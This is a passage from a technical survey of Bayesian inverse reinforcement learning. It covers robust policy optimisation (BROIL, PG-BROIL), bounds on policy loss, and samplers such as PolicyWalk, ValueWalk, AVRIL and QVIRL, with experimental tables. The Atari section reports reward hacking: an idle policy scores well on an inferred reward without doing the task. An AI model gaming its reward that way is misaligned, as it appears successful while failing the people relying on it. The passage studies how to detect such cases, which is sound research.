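A worst-case planner ignores how probable the worst case is. Suppose the chance that gravel is worth −8 were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10. At least one of 2,000 samples would probably contain the −8, and the planner would then avoid gravel. Drawing more samples would make it more cautious, even though the problem was the same. BROIL would choose gravel for every λ, because gravel's CVaR over the worst 10 per cent would be 2.89. Brown and colleagues warn that a car that considers only unlikely disasters might never merge onto a busy motorway.

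One experiment by Brown and colleagues concerns a factory with ageing machines. Replacing parts is expensive, while leaving them alone is usually cheap but occasionally very costly. There were no demonstrations, so they drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior. They defined the tail as the worst 1 per cent. The policy for the mean reward (λ = 1) never replaced anything. With λ = 0, the policy always replaced parts in the last of four stages of ageing and did so with some probability in the two stages before it. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved the CVaR while lowering the average return only slightly.

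Randomising hedges against uncertainty about the costs. BROIL takes the average return over many runs under each candidate reward, so a factory that replaces parts half the time incurs, on average, half the loss from each possible mistake. Randomising would help the owner of a single machine less, because on any given day the part is either kept or replaced.

In another experiment, a small grid has white and red cells of unknown cost and an exit. A single demonstration avoids the red cells and leaves the grid, but it does not cover the top right, where the shortest way out crosses red. With 2,000 posterior samples, the policy for the mean reward took the shortcut. With λ = 0 and a tail of 5 per cent, the route depended on how BROIL measured performance:

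- Using the policy's own return, it still crossed one red cell, because white cells might be costly too and the longer route has more of them.
- Using the difference between the policy's return and the demonstrator's, it avoided red altogether. The demonstrator had only visited white cells, so a high cost for white would count against both.

Brown and colleagues also tested maximum entropy IRL and LPAL, a worst-case method from 2008. LPAL avoided red, but its objective of matching the demonstrator's feature totals exactly made it act so randomly that it did not always leave quickly. Maximum entropy IRL sometimes took the shortcut and sometimes moved away from the exit. Both versions of BROIL did better than these methods. But Brown and colleagues scored every policy on the posterior that BROIL had used for planning, so the comparison shows that the optimisation works but does not show whether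 the demonstrator would have preferred the result.

### Bounds on how badly a policy might do

An analyst may also want to check an existing policy, wherever it came from. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations to lift patients out of bed. If the possible loss is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations before anyone uses it. Their method has three steps:

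1. Draw reward functions from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each region of rewards in proportion to its probability.
2. For each sampled reward, compute the difference in value between the best policy and the policy under examination.
3. Sort these losses and read off a high quantile, going slightly further up the list to allow for the limited number of samples.

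With 1,000 samples, the 95 per cent sample quantile is the 950th smallest loss. The method returns the 961st instead, which gives 95 per cent confidence that the returned loss is at least as large as the true quantile. This margin assumes independent samples, but successive steps of a random walk are similar, so the real margin of error is probably larger.

Brown and Niekum required the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1, since the loss would otherwise have no upper limit. They tested the bounds on 200 random grids of 81 cells, with known true rewards and optimal demonstrations. The policies came from Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching method. The table shows how far each bound exceeded the true loss on average and how often the bound held.

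| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Trials in which it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, 95 per cent quantile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| Bayesian, 99 per cent quantile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire's theoretical bound (2008) | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

With these weights and a discount factor of 0.9, no policy on these grids can lose more than 10, so the theoretical bound is useless here. It would need 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight as the 95 per cent Bayesian bound is with one demonstration. However, unlike the Bayesian bounds, it does not depend on a prior or a value of β. The prior in this test matched how Brown and Niekum generated the true rewards.

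They also tried demonstrators who took a random action 20 per cent of the time. With β between 1 and 10 the bounds were still reliable, but with β = 50 they were often too low, because the method treated the random actions as deliberate.

In a driving simulation, they compared their bound with a worst-case bound, which is the largest difference between the policy and the demonstration in any single feature. The only demonstration was 100 steps of driving in which the car changed lanes at random but never hit another car.

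| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound on loss | Bayesian bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The Bayesian bound ranks the policies correctly, but the worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last because it uses the lanes in different proportions from the demonstrator. A reward that made lane choice all-important would penalise this heavily, but such a reward is very unlikely given how the demonstrator drove. A later paper, *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), uses similar bounds to decide when a robot has seen enough demonstrations.

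### Bayesian REX

Both BROIL and these bounds need samples from a posterior, and standard Bayesian IRL solves a planning problem for each sample. In a video game, that means training a new policy for each one. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX), which avoids this.

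The method learns from rankings of the demonstrations instead of from the demonstrator's individual actions. If R(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ, the likelihood of the rankings is the product, over all ranked pairs, of

exp(βR(better)) / (exp(βR(better)) + exp(βR(worse)))

This is the softmax of the previous section, applied to whole trajectories. It contains no Q-values, so testing a candidate reward only requires summing it along the recorded trajectories. The demonstrations can be poor, as long as someone can say which are better.

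To make this addition fast, a neural network first learns to summarise each game screen in 64 numbers, φ(s). It trains on the demonstrations by predicting which of two trajectories ranks higher, which action led from one screen to the next, what will happen next and how much time separates two screens, and by reconstructing the screen from the 64 numbers. Brown and colleagues then freeze the network and write the reward as w · φ(s), where the weight vector w has length 1. The total reward of a trajectory is w · Φ, where Φ is the sum of φ(s) over its screens. The system computes Φ once per demonstration, and MCMC then changes only the 64 weights.

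Using 66 ranked pairs from twelve demonstrations, Bayesian REX drew 100,000 samples in about 5 minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian IRL would have needed more than 10 hours on a powerful graphics processor to produce one sample. Evaluating a policy is just as quick, because the analyst only has to run it, record its average feature totals and multiply them by each sampled weight vector.

Brown and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 random grids of 36 cells, which are small enough for standard Bayesian IRL. The table shows the average policy loss for different numbers of trajectories.

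| Method | Data | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL | Optimal demonstrations | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX | Random behaviour, correctly ranked | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX | Optimal demonstrations, ranked above random behaviour | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Bayesian IRL | Random behaviour | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |

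Ten or more ranked examples of random behaviour were as informative as the same number of optimal demonstrations. Bayesian IRL did badly with random behaviour because it assumed a nearly perfect expert (β = 50). Labelling the trajectories as good or bad reduced its loss with 20 trajectories to 0.843 at best, compared with 0.006 for Bayesian REX. With only optimal demonstrations, Bayesian IRL did better than Bayesian REX from the start, and its advantage grew with more data.

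On five Atari games, Brown and colleagues gave Bayesian REX a set of 12 mediocre demonstrations, correctly ranked but without their scores. They trained policies on the posterior mean reward and on the MAP reward. One baseline, the 2019 method T-REX, uses the same rankings but returns a single reward. Another baseline, GAIL, cannot use rankings, so it received ten demonstrations comparable to the best of the 12.

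| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, mean | Bayesian REX, MAP | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 | 370 |

Two tables in the paper's appendix swap the mean and MAP labels, but the paper's separate tests of the same players mostly agree with the labels used here. All ten Bayesian REX players beat the best demonstration. T-REX also beat it in every game, so these scores support learning from rankings more than they support keeping a distribution over rewards. The distribution is particularly useful for checking policies.

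### What the bounds caught and missed

For each game, Brown and colleagues computed the 5 per cent quantile of return over the posterior for four policies at different stages of training and for one that does nothing. Unlike the bounds on loss above, this is a lower bound on return, so higher is better. In some games, the policy that does nothing survives until the emulator stops, after about 100,000 steps. If an inferred reward gives even a little credit for each step, this policy appears to play very well.

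| Game | Policy | Predicted mean | 5% bound | True score | 5% bound after new rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best of the four players | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | |
| Breakout | Best of the four players | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 | 17.1 |
| Breakout | Trained on the MAP reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 | 289.1 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 | −13.5 |
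| Seaquest | Best of the four players | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 | 1.5 |
| Seaquest | Does nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 | −578.2 |

In Beam Rider, an analyst using the mean would have chosen the policy that does nothing. Its bound is very low because some plausible rewards penalise it severely. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the inferred reward without doing the task.

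In Breakout, choosing by the bound would have favored a policy that did nothing over an excellent one that scored 401. The best demonstration scored only 32, so none showed the upper layers of bricks being hit, and the rankings could not rule out that only the lower bricks should be hit. Brown and colleagues then added one recording of each policy to the ranking, with the excellent policy at the top and the idle one at the bottom, and the new bounds ranked both correctly.

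The bound failed in Seaquest, where it favoured a policy that does nothing. At least 95 per cent of the sampled rewards gave this idle policy a return above 842, while the bounds for the four real players were all below 26. Adding one ranked recording of the idle policy corrected the error.

Such a bound detects disagreement among the sampled rewards. It can show that a policy's value depends on something the demonstrations did not settle, but it cannot distinguish a bad policy from an unfamiliar good one. It also misses mistakes that nearly all the samples share. If the 64 features omit something important, every sampled reward omits it too. Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the random walk has covered the posterior and the rankings are accurate.

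A further difficulty is that training a policy on the inferred reward favours whatever that reward overvalues. In another Beam Rider test, Brown and colleagues compared the first 2,000 steps of two players. The one trained on the true score scored 2,135, and the one trained on the Bayesian REX reward scored 649. The bound was higher for the worse player, at 38.1 compared with 19.5.

Game length can also distort the bound. In a test where a person played Space Invaders in several ways, hiding behind a shelter without shooting scored nothing but had a bound of 39.0, higher than the 25.9 for shooting only some of the aliens, which scored 315. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps, the bounds were in the correct order.

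Other ways of estimating uncertainty also failed in some cases. An ensemble of five separately trained reward networks gave the idle Seaquest policy a very low bound, but also ranked the three better players below the worst one. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network, failed to flag the idle policy in three of the five games.

### Robust policies for larger problems

BROIL's linear programme requires a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, remove both requirements. Their version, PG-BROIL, improves a neural network policy by trial and error:

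1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Compute its average return under every sampled reward.
3. Find which rewards fall in the worst part of the posterior for this policy.
4. Adjust the policy to raise its return, giving a weight of λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) to the rewards in the tail and λ to the rest.

With λ = 0.8 and a tail of 5 per cent, each reward in the tail has a weight of 4.8 and each reward outside it has a weight of 0.8, so a tail reward counts six times as much. Testing many rewards takes extra computation but no extra trials, because the same trajectories can be used for all of them.

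In one simulation, a vehicle could cut through a grey area that was beneficial on average but carried a 5 per cent chance of a penalty of 500. It drove through the area when λ was high and took the longer route around it when λ was low. Training became unstable near λ = 0. The policy for λ = 0 had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the policy for λ = 0.2, even though λ = 0 optimises only the CVaR.

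Javed and colleagues also tested a robot that should pick up rubbish and stay out of a grey border. They used Bayesian REX to compute the posterior over rewards from only three ranked pairs of demonstrations. Behavioural cloning and GAIL received only the better demonstration from each pair.

| Method | Rubbish collected | Steps in the grey border |
|---|---|---|
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 |
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 |
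| Single reward fitted to the rankings | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Bayesian REX, mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The better demonstrations spent more time in the white central area, so the mean reward assigned about as much value to being there as to collecting rubbish. A robot could therefore score well on the mean reward by wandering around. Many of the sampled rewards differed in the value they gave the white area but were consistent about rubbish, so collecting rubbish was the safer choice, and caution about the reward made the robot more active in this case.

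PG-BROIL also did best in a simulated version of Atari Boxing, scoring 23.9 against 1.7 for the next best method. In a robot arm task, it spent an average of 1.7 steps in a region that no demonstration had entered, compared with 13.5 for a policy optimized for the mean reward, and reached the target about as often.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. For the rubbish and boxing tasks, Javed and colleagues report the λ that worked best, which a user could not have identified without knowing the true reward. They also reduced the posterior to 20 samples, so a 5 per cent tail contained only one reward. In the rubbish task, PG-BROIL was therefore balancing average performance across the samples against performance under the worst one, which is close to the worst-case planning that BROIL was meant to replace.

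### Later approaches

Later work uses both kinds of objective. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, derives one policy from the mean return and another from the worst 10 per cent. For language models, *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) uses a weighted sum like BROIL's, but replaces the mean with a single preferred reward model and the CVaR with a worst-case term.

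*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that one reward can sometimes replace the whole distribution even for a cautious system. Language model training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If κ is the strength of this penalty, the cautious replacement for an uncertain reward r is

−κ log E[exp(−r/κ)]

For the gravel, this is 1.17 when κ = 10, which is still better than the road. When κ = 1, it is −5.7. As κ grows, it approaches the mean of 1.9.

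*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains a policy to divide its behaviour among the candidate rewards in proportion to their probabilities. In its experiments, this method was more robust to noisy rewards than cautious methods based on ensembles. The method suits tasks where variety is useful and a single mistake does little harm. In the gravel example, such a policy would take the gravel nine times out of ten. Its mean return would be 1.81, and its return would be −7.1 if the pessimistic candidate is true.

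## How much computation each approach needs

Most of the decision methods in the previous section need a posterior over reward functions. Inferring one can take a great deal of computation, because the usual likelihood depends on optimal Q-values, which a system must find by planning for each candidate reward.

### One fit, one loop or thousands of samples

Behavioural cloning avoids this cost, since it only has to fit one model once.

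IRL methods that return a single reward usually have an outer loop that adjusts the reward and an inner loop that plans for each new version. A simple Bayesian sampler may have to plan for thousands of different rewards.

Suppose an IRL method makes 200 adjustments and a sampler tries 10,000 rewards, and each adjustment or tried reward requires planning once. On a small grid where planning takes a millisecond, the IRL method needs 0.2 seconds and the sampler needs 10 seconds. If planning takes an hour, the IRL method needs about eight days and the sampler about fourteen months. An hour is realistic for larger problems. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) notes that training a neural network to estimate Q-values for a video game can easily take hours.

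Even when every state can be listed in a table, computation grows quickly with the number of states. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a running time proportional to |S|²|A|L for an exact algorithm, where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions and L the length of the longest demonstration. Doubling both sides of a square grid quadruples the number of states and makes the calculation take 16 times as long. A robot with six sensors, each rounded to ten levels, has a million states, so |S|² is a trillion.

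In problems of that size, planning usually means reinforcement learning by trial and error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this approach counter-intuitive because it replaces the fairly easy problem of imitating an expert with a hard problem that the learner must solve repeatedly. For each new reward, the learner has to explore the environment to find where the reward is high.

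One way to reduce the computation is to update the reward without waiting for the inner loop to finish. The algorithm in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng and Garcia, 2022) alternates between improving the policy once and adjusting the reward once. IQ-Learn and GenPQR, described earlier, have no inner loop. Zeng and Garcia argue that IQ-Learn recovers less accurate rewards as a result, which matters for predicting behaviour in a changed environment.

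Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the inner loop but also use each solution to calculate how the best policy would shift if the reward changed slightly. This normally requires a matrix with an entry for every pair of policy parameters, or 100 million entries for a policy with 10,000 parameters. They proved that one can estimate this matrix from the policy's own trajectories at an exact solution of the inner problem, and they store only a compressed version. For the same policy, a compressed version with 50 rows would have 500,000 entries. On two small control problems, the resulting policies were competitive with those of the single-loop method.

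### PolicyWalk

These shortcuts follow one reward as it improves, but a sampler has to visit many. Ramachandran and Amir reduced the planning in their 2007 sampler, PolicyWalk, by keeping track of the best policy for the current reward. PolicyWalk moves between points on a grid in the space of reward functions:

1. Pick a random reward function on the grid and find its optimal policy.
2. Pick one of the neighbouring reward functions at random.
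3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the new reward.
4. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the policy's own choice, plan again, starting from the current policy.
5. Divide the posterior density of the new reward by that of the current one. Move to the new reward with this probability, or with certainty if the ratio exceeds 1. Then return to step 2.

Because step 5 uses only a ratio, P(D) cancels and nobody has to compute it.

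In the example of the robot in the storeroom, corridor and charging bay, the current rewards are 0, 0 and 10, and PolicyWalk proposes raising the corridor's reward to 1. If the robot keeps going right, the Q-values for left and right become 2.75 and 5.5 in the storeroom, 3.75 and 11 in the corridor, and 15.5 and 20 in the bay. Going right is still best in every room, so PolicyWalk does not need to plan. If the record contains one move to the right in each room, the record's likelihood falls from 0.613 to 0.610 with β = 0.4 and the full softmax. Under a uniform prior, PolicyWalk then accepts the new reward with probability 0.995.

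Step 3 takes less computation than planning because the Q-values of a fixed policy are weighted sums of the rewards. When the policy changes, the new one is usually similar, so a few rounds of policy improvement are enough to find it. However, each step of the walk changes the reward very little, so PolicyWalk may need thousands of steps to reach a substantially different explanation.

### The bound on the number of steps

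Ramachandran and Amir also proved an upper bound on the number of steps PolicyWalk needs. Suppose there are N states and the prior is uniform between −R_max and R_max. If R_max shrinks in proportion to 1/N, PolicyWalk comes within ε of the posterior in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps.

The proof uses a 1993 lemma by Applegate and Kannan about random walks in a cube. Such a walk is fast if the logarithm of the density is nearly concave, meaning roughly that it has no deep valleys between separate peaks. Let c be the largest departure from concavity. The lemma's limit on the number of steps contains the factor e²ᶜ, and Ramachandran and Amir use

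c = 2βN R_max / (1 − γ)

With R_max = 1/N, the number of states cancels and c is a constant. For β = 1 and γ = 0.9, that constant is 20, and e²ᶜ is about 2 × 10¹⁷, a factor that O-notation omits. If R_max stays at 1, c reaches 2,000 with only 100 states, which makes the bound useless.

Requiring small rewards affects the inference, because shrinking the rewards while β stays fixed describes a less consistent expert. Ramachandran and Amir say the requirement is not really a restriction, since one can multiply the mean reward by a positive constant afterwards without changing the optimal policy, but this argument applies only to planning.

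With 1,000 states, γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1/1,000, no two Q-values can differ by more than 0.02. An expert with β = 1 choosing between two actions would take the better one at most 50.5 per cent of the time. The analyst would be treating the demonstrations as almost random, and multiplying the inferred reward by 1,000 afterwards would not recover the lost information. To describe the original expert, the analyst has to multiply β by N, which makes c grow with N again. The theorem therefore guarantees fast sampling only when each action provides very little information about the reward.

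The proof also treats the log-likelihood as a sum of N Q-values, although the log-likelihood has one term for each recorded action. The formula for c should use the number of recorded actions instead of N, so the result also requires that this number grow no faster than the number of states. Chan and van der Schaar add that the bound does not apply when there are infinitely many states.

An upper limit this loose does not show that PolicyWalk is slow in practice, but later measurements do.

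### A recent sampler and the limits of parallel computing

The sampler in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) still plans inside every likelihood calculation, using 100 passes through the Bellman equation each time. Its task is harder than PolicyWalk's because it also infers how many experts with different preferences produced the demonstrations.

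One test used a grid of 100 cells and 20 trajectories of 20 steps from two experts. Sampling for 500 rounds took 134 seconds and assigned every trajectory to the right expert. In another test, the sampler's output still had three experts after 300 rounds. A user who does not know the right answer may find it hard to tell when such a sampler has run long enough.

Katupilla and Lakshminath cut the time for 100 rounds from 41 seconds to 8.6 by dividing the trajectories among eight processors, but their score for grouping the trajectories correctly fell from 0.80 to 0.14. A perfect grouping scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. Each processor had adjusted its own copy of the reward weights, and the program that merged the results treated slightly different copies as different experts. They think updating the weights in one place would solve this. With 16 processors, the time rose to 10.3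 seconds because coordination took more time than the extra processors saved.

### Estimating the likelihood from other tasks

An analyst can avoid planning by calculating the likelihood differently. Bayesian REX does this with rankings of whole trajectories. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead uses demonstrations from earlier tasks whose reward functions are already known. For example, a hospital that wants to infer a new doctor's goals might have treatment records from several other doctors who wrote down theirs.

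Kernel density Bayesian IRL (KD-BIRL) samples rewards without computing Q-values. It estimates how likely an action is under a candidate reward by checking how often earlier experts with similar rewards took similar actions in similar states. A kernel, a function that decreases with distance, gives closer examples more weight.

Mandyam and colleagues proved that, as the amount of data grows, the posterior concentrates on rewards that predict the same behaviour as the true one. The result holds only if the earlier tasks cover the range of possible rewards, but each of their experiments used only two to four earlier reward functions.

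The method also works poorly when there are many unknown rewards. On a grid of 25 cells with a separate reward for each, the posterior mean was correctly highest at the goal but was wrong in some other cells. On a grid of 100 cells, Mandyam and colleagues got accurate results by reducing the reward to two weights, one for each coordinate.

They also tested a simulator of sepsis treatment in which 46 measurements describe a patient. A neural network compressed the measurements and the treatment into three features. With fewer than 1,000 recorded actions from the new task, KD-BIRL's inferred rewards led to policies that performed at least as well as those from AVRIL, a faster Bayesian method described below. KD-BIRL had the advantage of demonstrations from four other tasks, although one version of AVRIL used those tasks to set its prior.

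### ValueWalk

Planning is expensive in only one direction. Going from rewards to optimal Q-values requires many passes through the Bellman equation, but going from Q-values to rewards takes one:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

In the robot example, the Q-values for left and right are 15 and 20 in the bay, and the best Q-value in the corridor is 10. The reward for going left from the bay is therefore 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10, and the reward for going right, which keeps the robot in the bay, is 20 − 0.5 × 20 = 10. The same calculation gives 0 for the other four actions. Computing Q-values from rewards takes repeated passes. Reducing an initial error by a factor of 2,000 can take 11 passes with a discount factor of 0.5 and about 760 with 0.99.

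Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a sampler called ValueWalk around this asymmetry. It takes its random steps among Q-values instead of rewards:

1. Propose a Q-value for every action in every state.
2. Compute the corresponding rewards with the equation above.
3. Find the prior density of those rewards, and multiply it by a factor that corrects for the change from rewards to Q-values.
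4. Compute the likelihood of the demonstrations directly from the Q-values.
5. Multiply the prior and the likelihood, and use the result to accept or reject the Q-values and the rewards together.

Bajgar and colleagues proved that the accepted rewards follow the true posterior in the long run. They also found that leaving out the correction factor made little difference in practice.

The simpler calculation also gives the slope of the posterior with little computation, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This form of MCMC follows the slope to propose distant points that are still plausible, while PolicyWalk moves to a neighbouring grid point.

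Successive steps of a random walk are similar, so Bajgar and colleagues measured the time per effective sample, the equivalent of one independent sample. The second column shows a version of PolicyWalk that uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo but still samples rewards.

| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
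| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

At these speeds, 1,000 effective samples for the grid of 144 states would take PolicyWalk about 68 hours and ValueWalk 13 minutes. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes the process 13 times faster, and sampling Q-values makes it another 24 times faster. ValueWalk's time barely rose between 36 and 144 states, but three grids are too few to establish how it scales.

On the smallest grid, PolicyWalk and ValueWalk produced matching posteriors, so the extra speed did not change the answer. The samples also showed that the cells' rewards were related, which a separate range for each cell would miss. The expert always headed for a cell where the task ended. That cell's reward could be positive, or slightly negative if the other cells' rewards were negative too, because the expert might have been trying to escape them.

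Each ValueWalk sample includes the optimal Q-values for its reward. Bounding a policy's possible loss, as Brown and Niekum did, therefore doesn't require computing the best policy's value separately for each sampled reward.

For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a small neural network that estimates Q-values. Without a model of the environment, it uses the recorded next state in place of the average over possible next states. Bajgar and colleagues tested it in 2024 on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-part pendulum and landing a spacecraft. Sampling took between 2 and 19 hours, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes. The networks were tiny, with roughly 900 parameters for the spacecraft. Sampling happens only once, and the resulting policies chose actions in less than a millisecond.

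With 15 demonstrations, both methods came close to the expert on all three tasks, but ValueWalk got there with fewer. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that AVRIL needed more because it keeps only one set of Q-values. With a single demonstration of the spacecraft task, AVRIL gave the expert's later actions an average log-probability of about −10, or a probability of about 1 in 20,000, although there were only four actions to choose from.

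### AVRIL and its single Q-function

Chan and van der Schaar developed AVRIL (approximate variational reward imitation learning) for cases like hospital care, where nobody can test unfinished policies on patients. It learns from records alone and uses variational inference, which replaces sampling with a search through a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, for the one closest to the posterior. This turns inference into an optimisation problem, which neural networks can handle quickly.

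AVRIL trains two networks together. One gives a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, or for each action in it. The other gives Q-values. For each recorded step from (s, a) to (s′, a′), training maximises

log P(a | s, Q) − KL(q, prior) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))

where q is the Gaussian distribution of the reward. The first term is the behavioural cloning objective. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that penalises reward distributions far from the prior. The third connects the two networks by requiring the reward implied by the Q-values to be plausible under q. The number λ sets the strength of this connection.

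Chan and van der Schaar's objective doesn't require planning. They estimate that training is faster than MCMC by a factor roughly equal to the number of samples MCMC would need.

AVRIL's drawback is that its Q-network gives only one value for each action. In a true posterior, every reward function has its own optimal Q-values, but AVRIL compares all its rewards with the same Q-values, which imply just one reward for each step. The third term of its training objective makes the distribution too narrow by pulling it towards that reward.

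A short calculation shows how little the width may depend on the evidence. Suppose the prior is a standard normal distribution and the mean of q equals the reward that the Q-values imply. If v is the variance of q, the terms that contain it are

½(1 − λ) log v − ½v

and their sum is highest at v = 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5, the variance is 0.5 whether there is one demonstration or a thousand. With λ at 1 or above, it collapses to zero.

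*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found a similar sensitivity to λ on a grid of nine cells. With λ = 0.1, the distribution was essentially the prior. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five cells where it should have been between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.5, it was close to zero almost everywhere. Chan and van der Schaar give no rule for choosing λ.

AVRIL can still be useful for imitation. In 2021, Chan and van der Schaar compared methods for predicting, from intensive-care records, which patients doctors would put on a ventilator and which they would give antibiotics. AVRIL had the highest accuracy and average precision. Its inferred reward for ventilating a patient rose as the patient's blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense, but the records contain no true reward to compare it with. On a small grid, AVRIL was most uncertain in cells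 that the demonstrations had not visited.

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) build on this design in *MAVRL*, which adds comparisons, ratings and emergency stops to the demonstrations. Each kind of feedback has its own likelihood, and all of them share one reward distribution. The researchers found that combining several kinds of feedback gave better results than using one alone. MAVRL also uses a single Q-network, so it may have the same difficulty with the width of its posterior.

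### QVIRL

Like ValueWalk, Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), which appeared in August 2026, derives rewards from Q-values instead of the other way around. It learns a distribution over optimal Q-values and uses variational inference for speed.

QVIRL uses a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the Q-value, along with a short list of numbers describing the pair. QVIRL treats pairs with similar descriptions as having correlated Q-values. These correlations matter because the demonstrations reveal only differences between Q-values. An analyst may be very unsure of the Q-values of two actions in a state and still know which is higher.

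Second, QVIRL calculates the average probability of the expert's actions over the uncertain Q-values. This average has no exact formula, so QVIRL uses an approximation that reduces the influence of uncertain differences between Q-values. Suppose one action's mean Q-value is 1 higher than the other's, and β = 2. If the difference is certain, the expert takes the better action 88 per cent of the time. If the difference has a standard deviation of 2, the approximation gives about 70 per cent.

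Third, QVIRL needs the distribution of the next state's value, which is the maximum of several uncertain Q-values. Because this maximum is not Gaussian, QVIRL approximates it with Clark's 1961 method, which calculates the mean and variance of the larger of two Gaussian variables, treats the result as Gaussian and repeats this for each further action. For two independent Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the maximum has a mean of 0.56. A simpler version that uses only the action with the highest mean would give 0, but it works nearly as well in most cases.

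QVIRL never has to plan. It subtracts γ times the next state's value from the Q-value to get a Gaussian distribution for the reward, then adjusts its network to make the expert's actions probable while keeping the reward distribution close to the prior.

#### Accuracy of the posterior

The QVIRL paper tests the method on 100 random grids of 64 cells, each with five demonstrations of five steps. It uses 5,000 ValueWalk samples as a reference for the true posterior, and chooses the λ that brings AVRIL closest to that reference on ten separate grids.

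| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward distribution | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Difference from ValueWalk's predicted actions | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

A 90 per cent interval should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time, so QVIRL's intervals have the right width and AVRIL's are far too narrow. In the last row, though, QVIRL's predictions of the expert's actions were only slightly closer to ValueWalk's than AVRIL's were.

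The next table shows how policies based on each posterior performed. Returns are scaled so that 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the best possible return under the true reward. The last two columns show results for every policy evaluated using ValueWalk's posterior.

| Policy | Return under the true reward | Mean return over the posterior | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, highest mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
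| ValueWalk, highest CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, highest mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, highest CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, highest mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, highest CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

QVIRL's mean policy came close to ValueWalk's. AVRIL's was worse than acting at random, which suggests that its rewards are a poor basis for planning even where its Q-network imitates well. The best policy for the true reward has a CVaR below zero because it passes through safe cells that the demonstrations never visited and so never showed to be safe.

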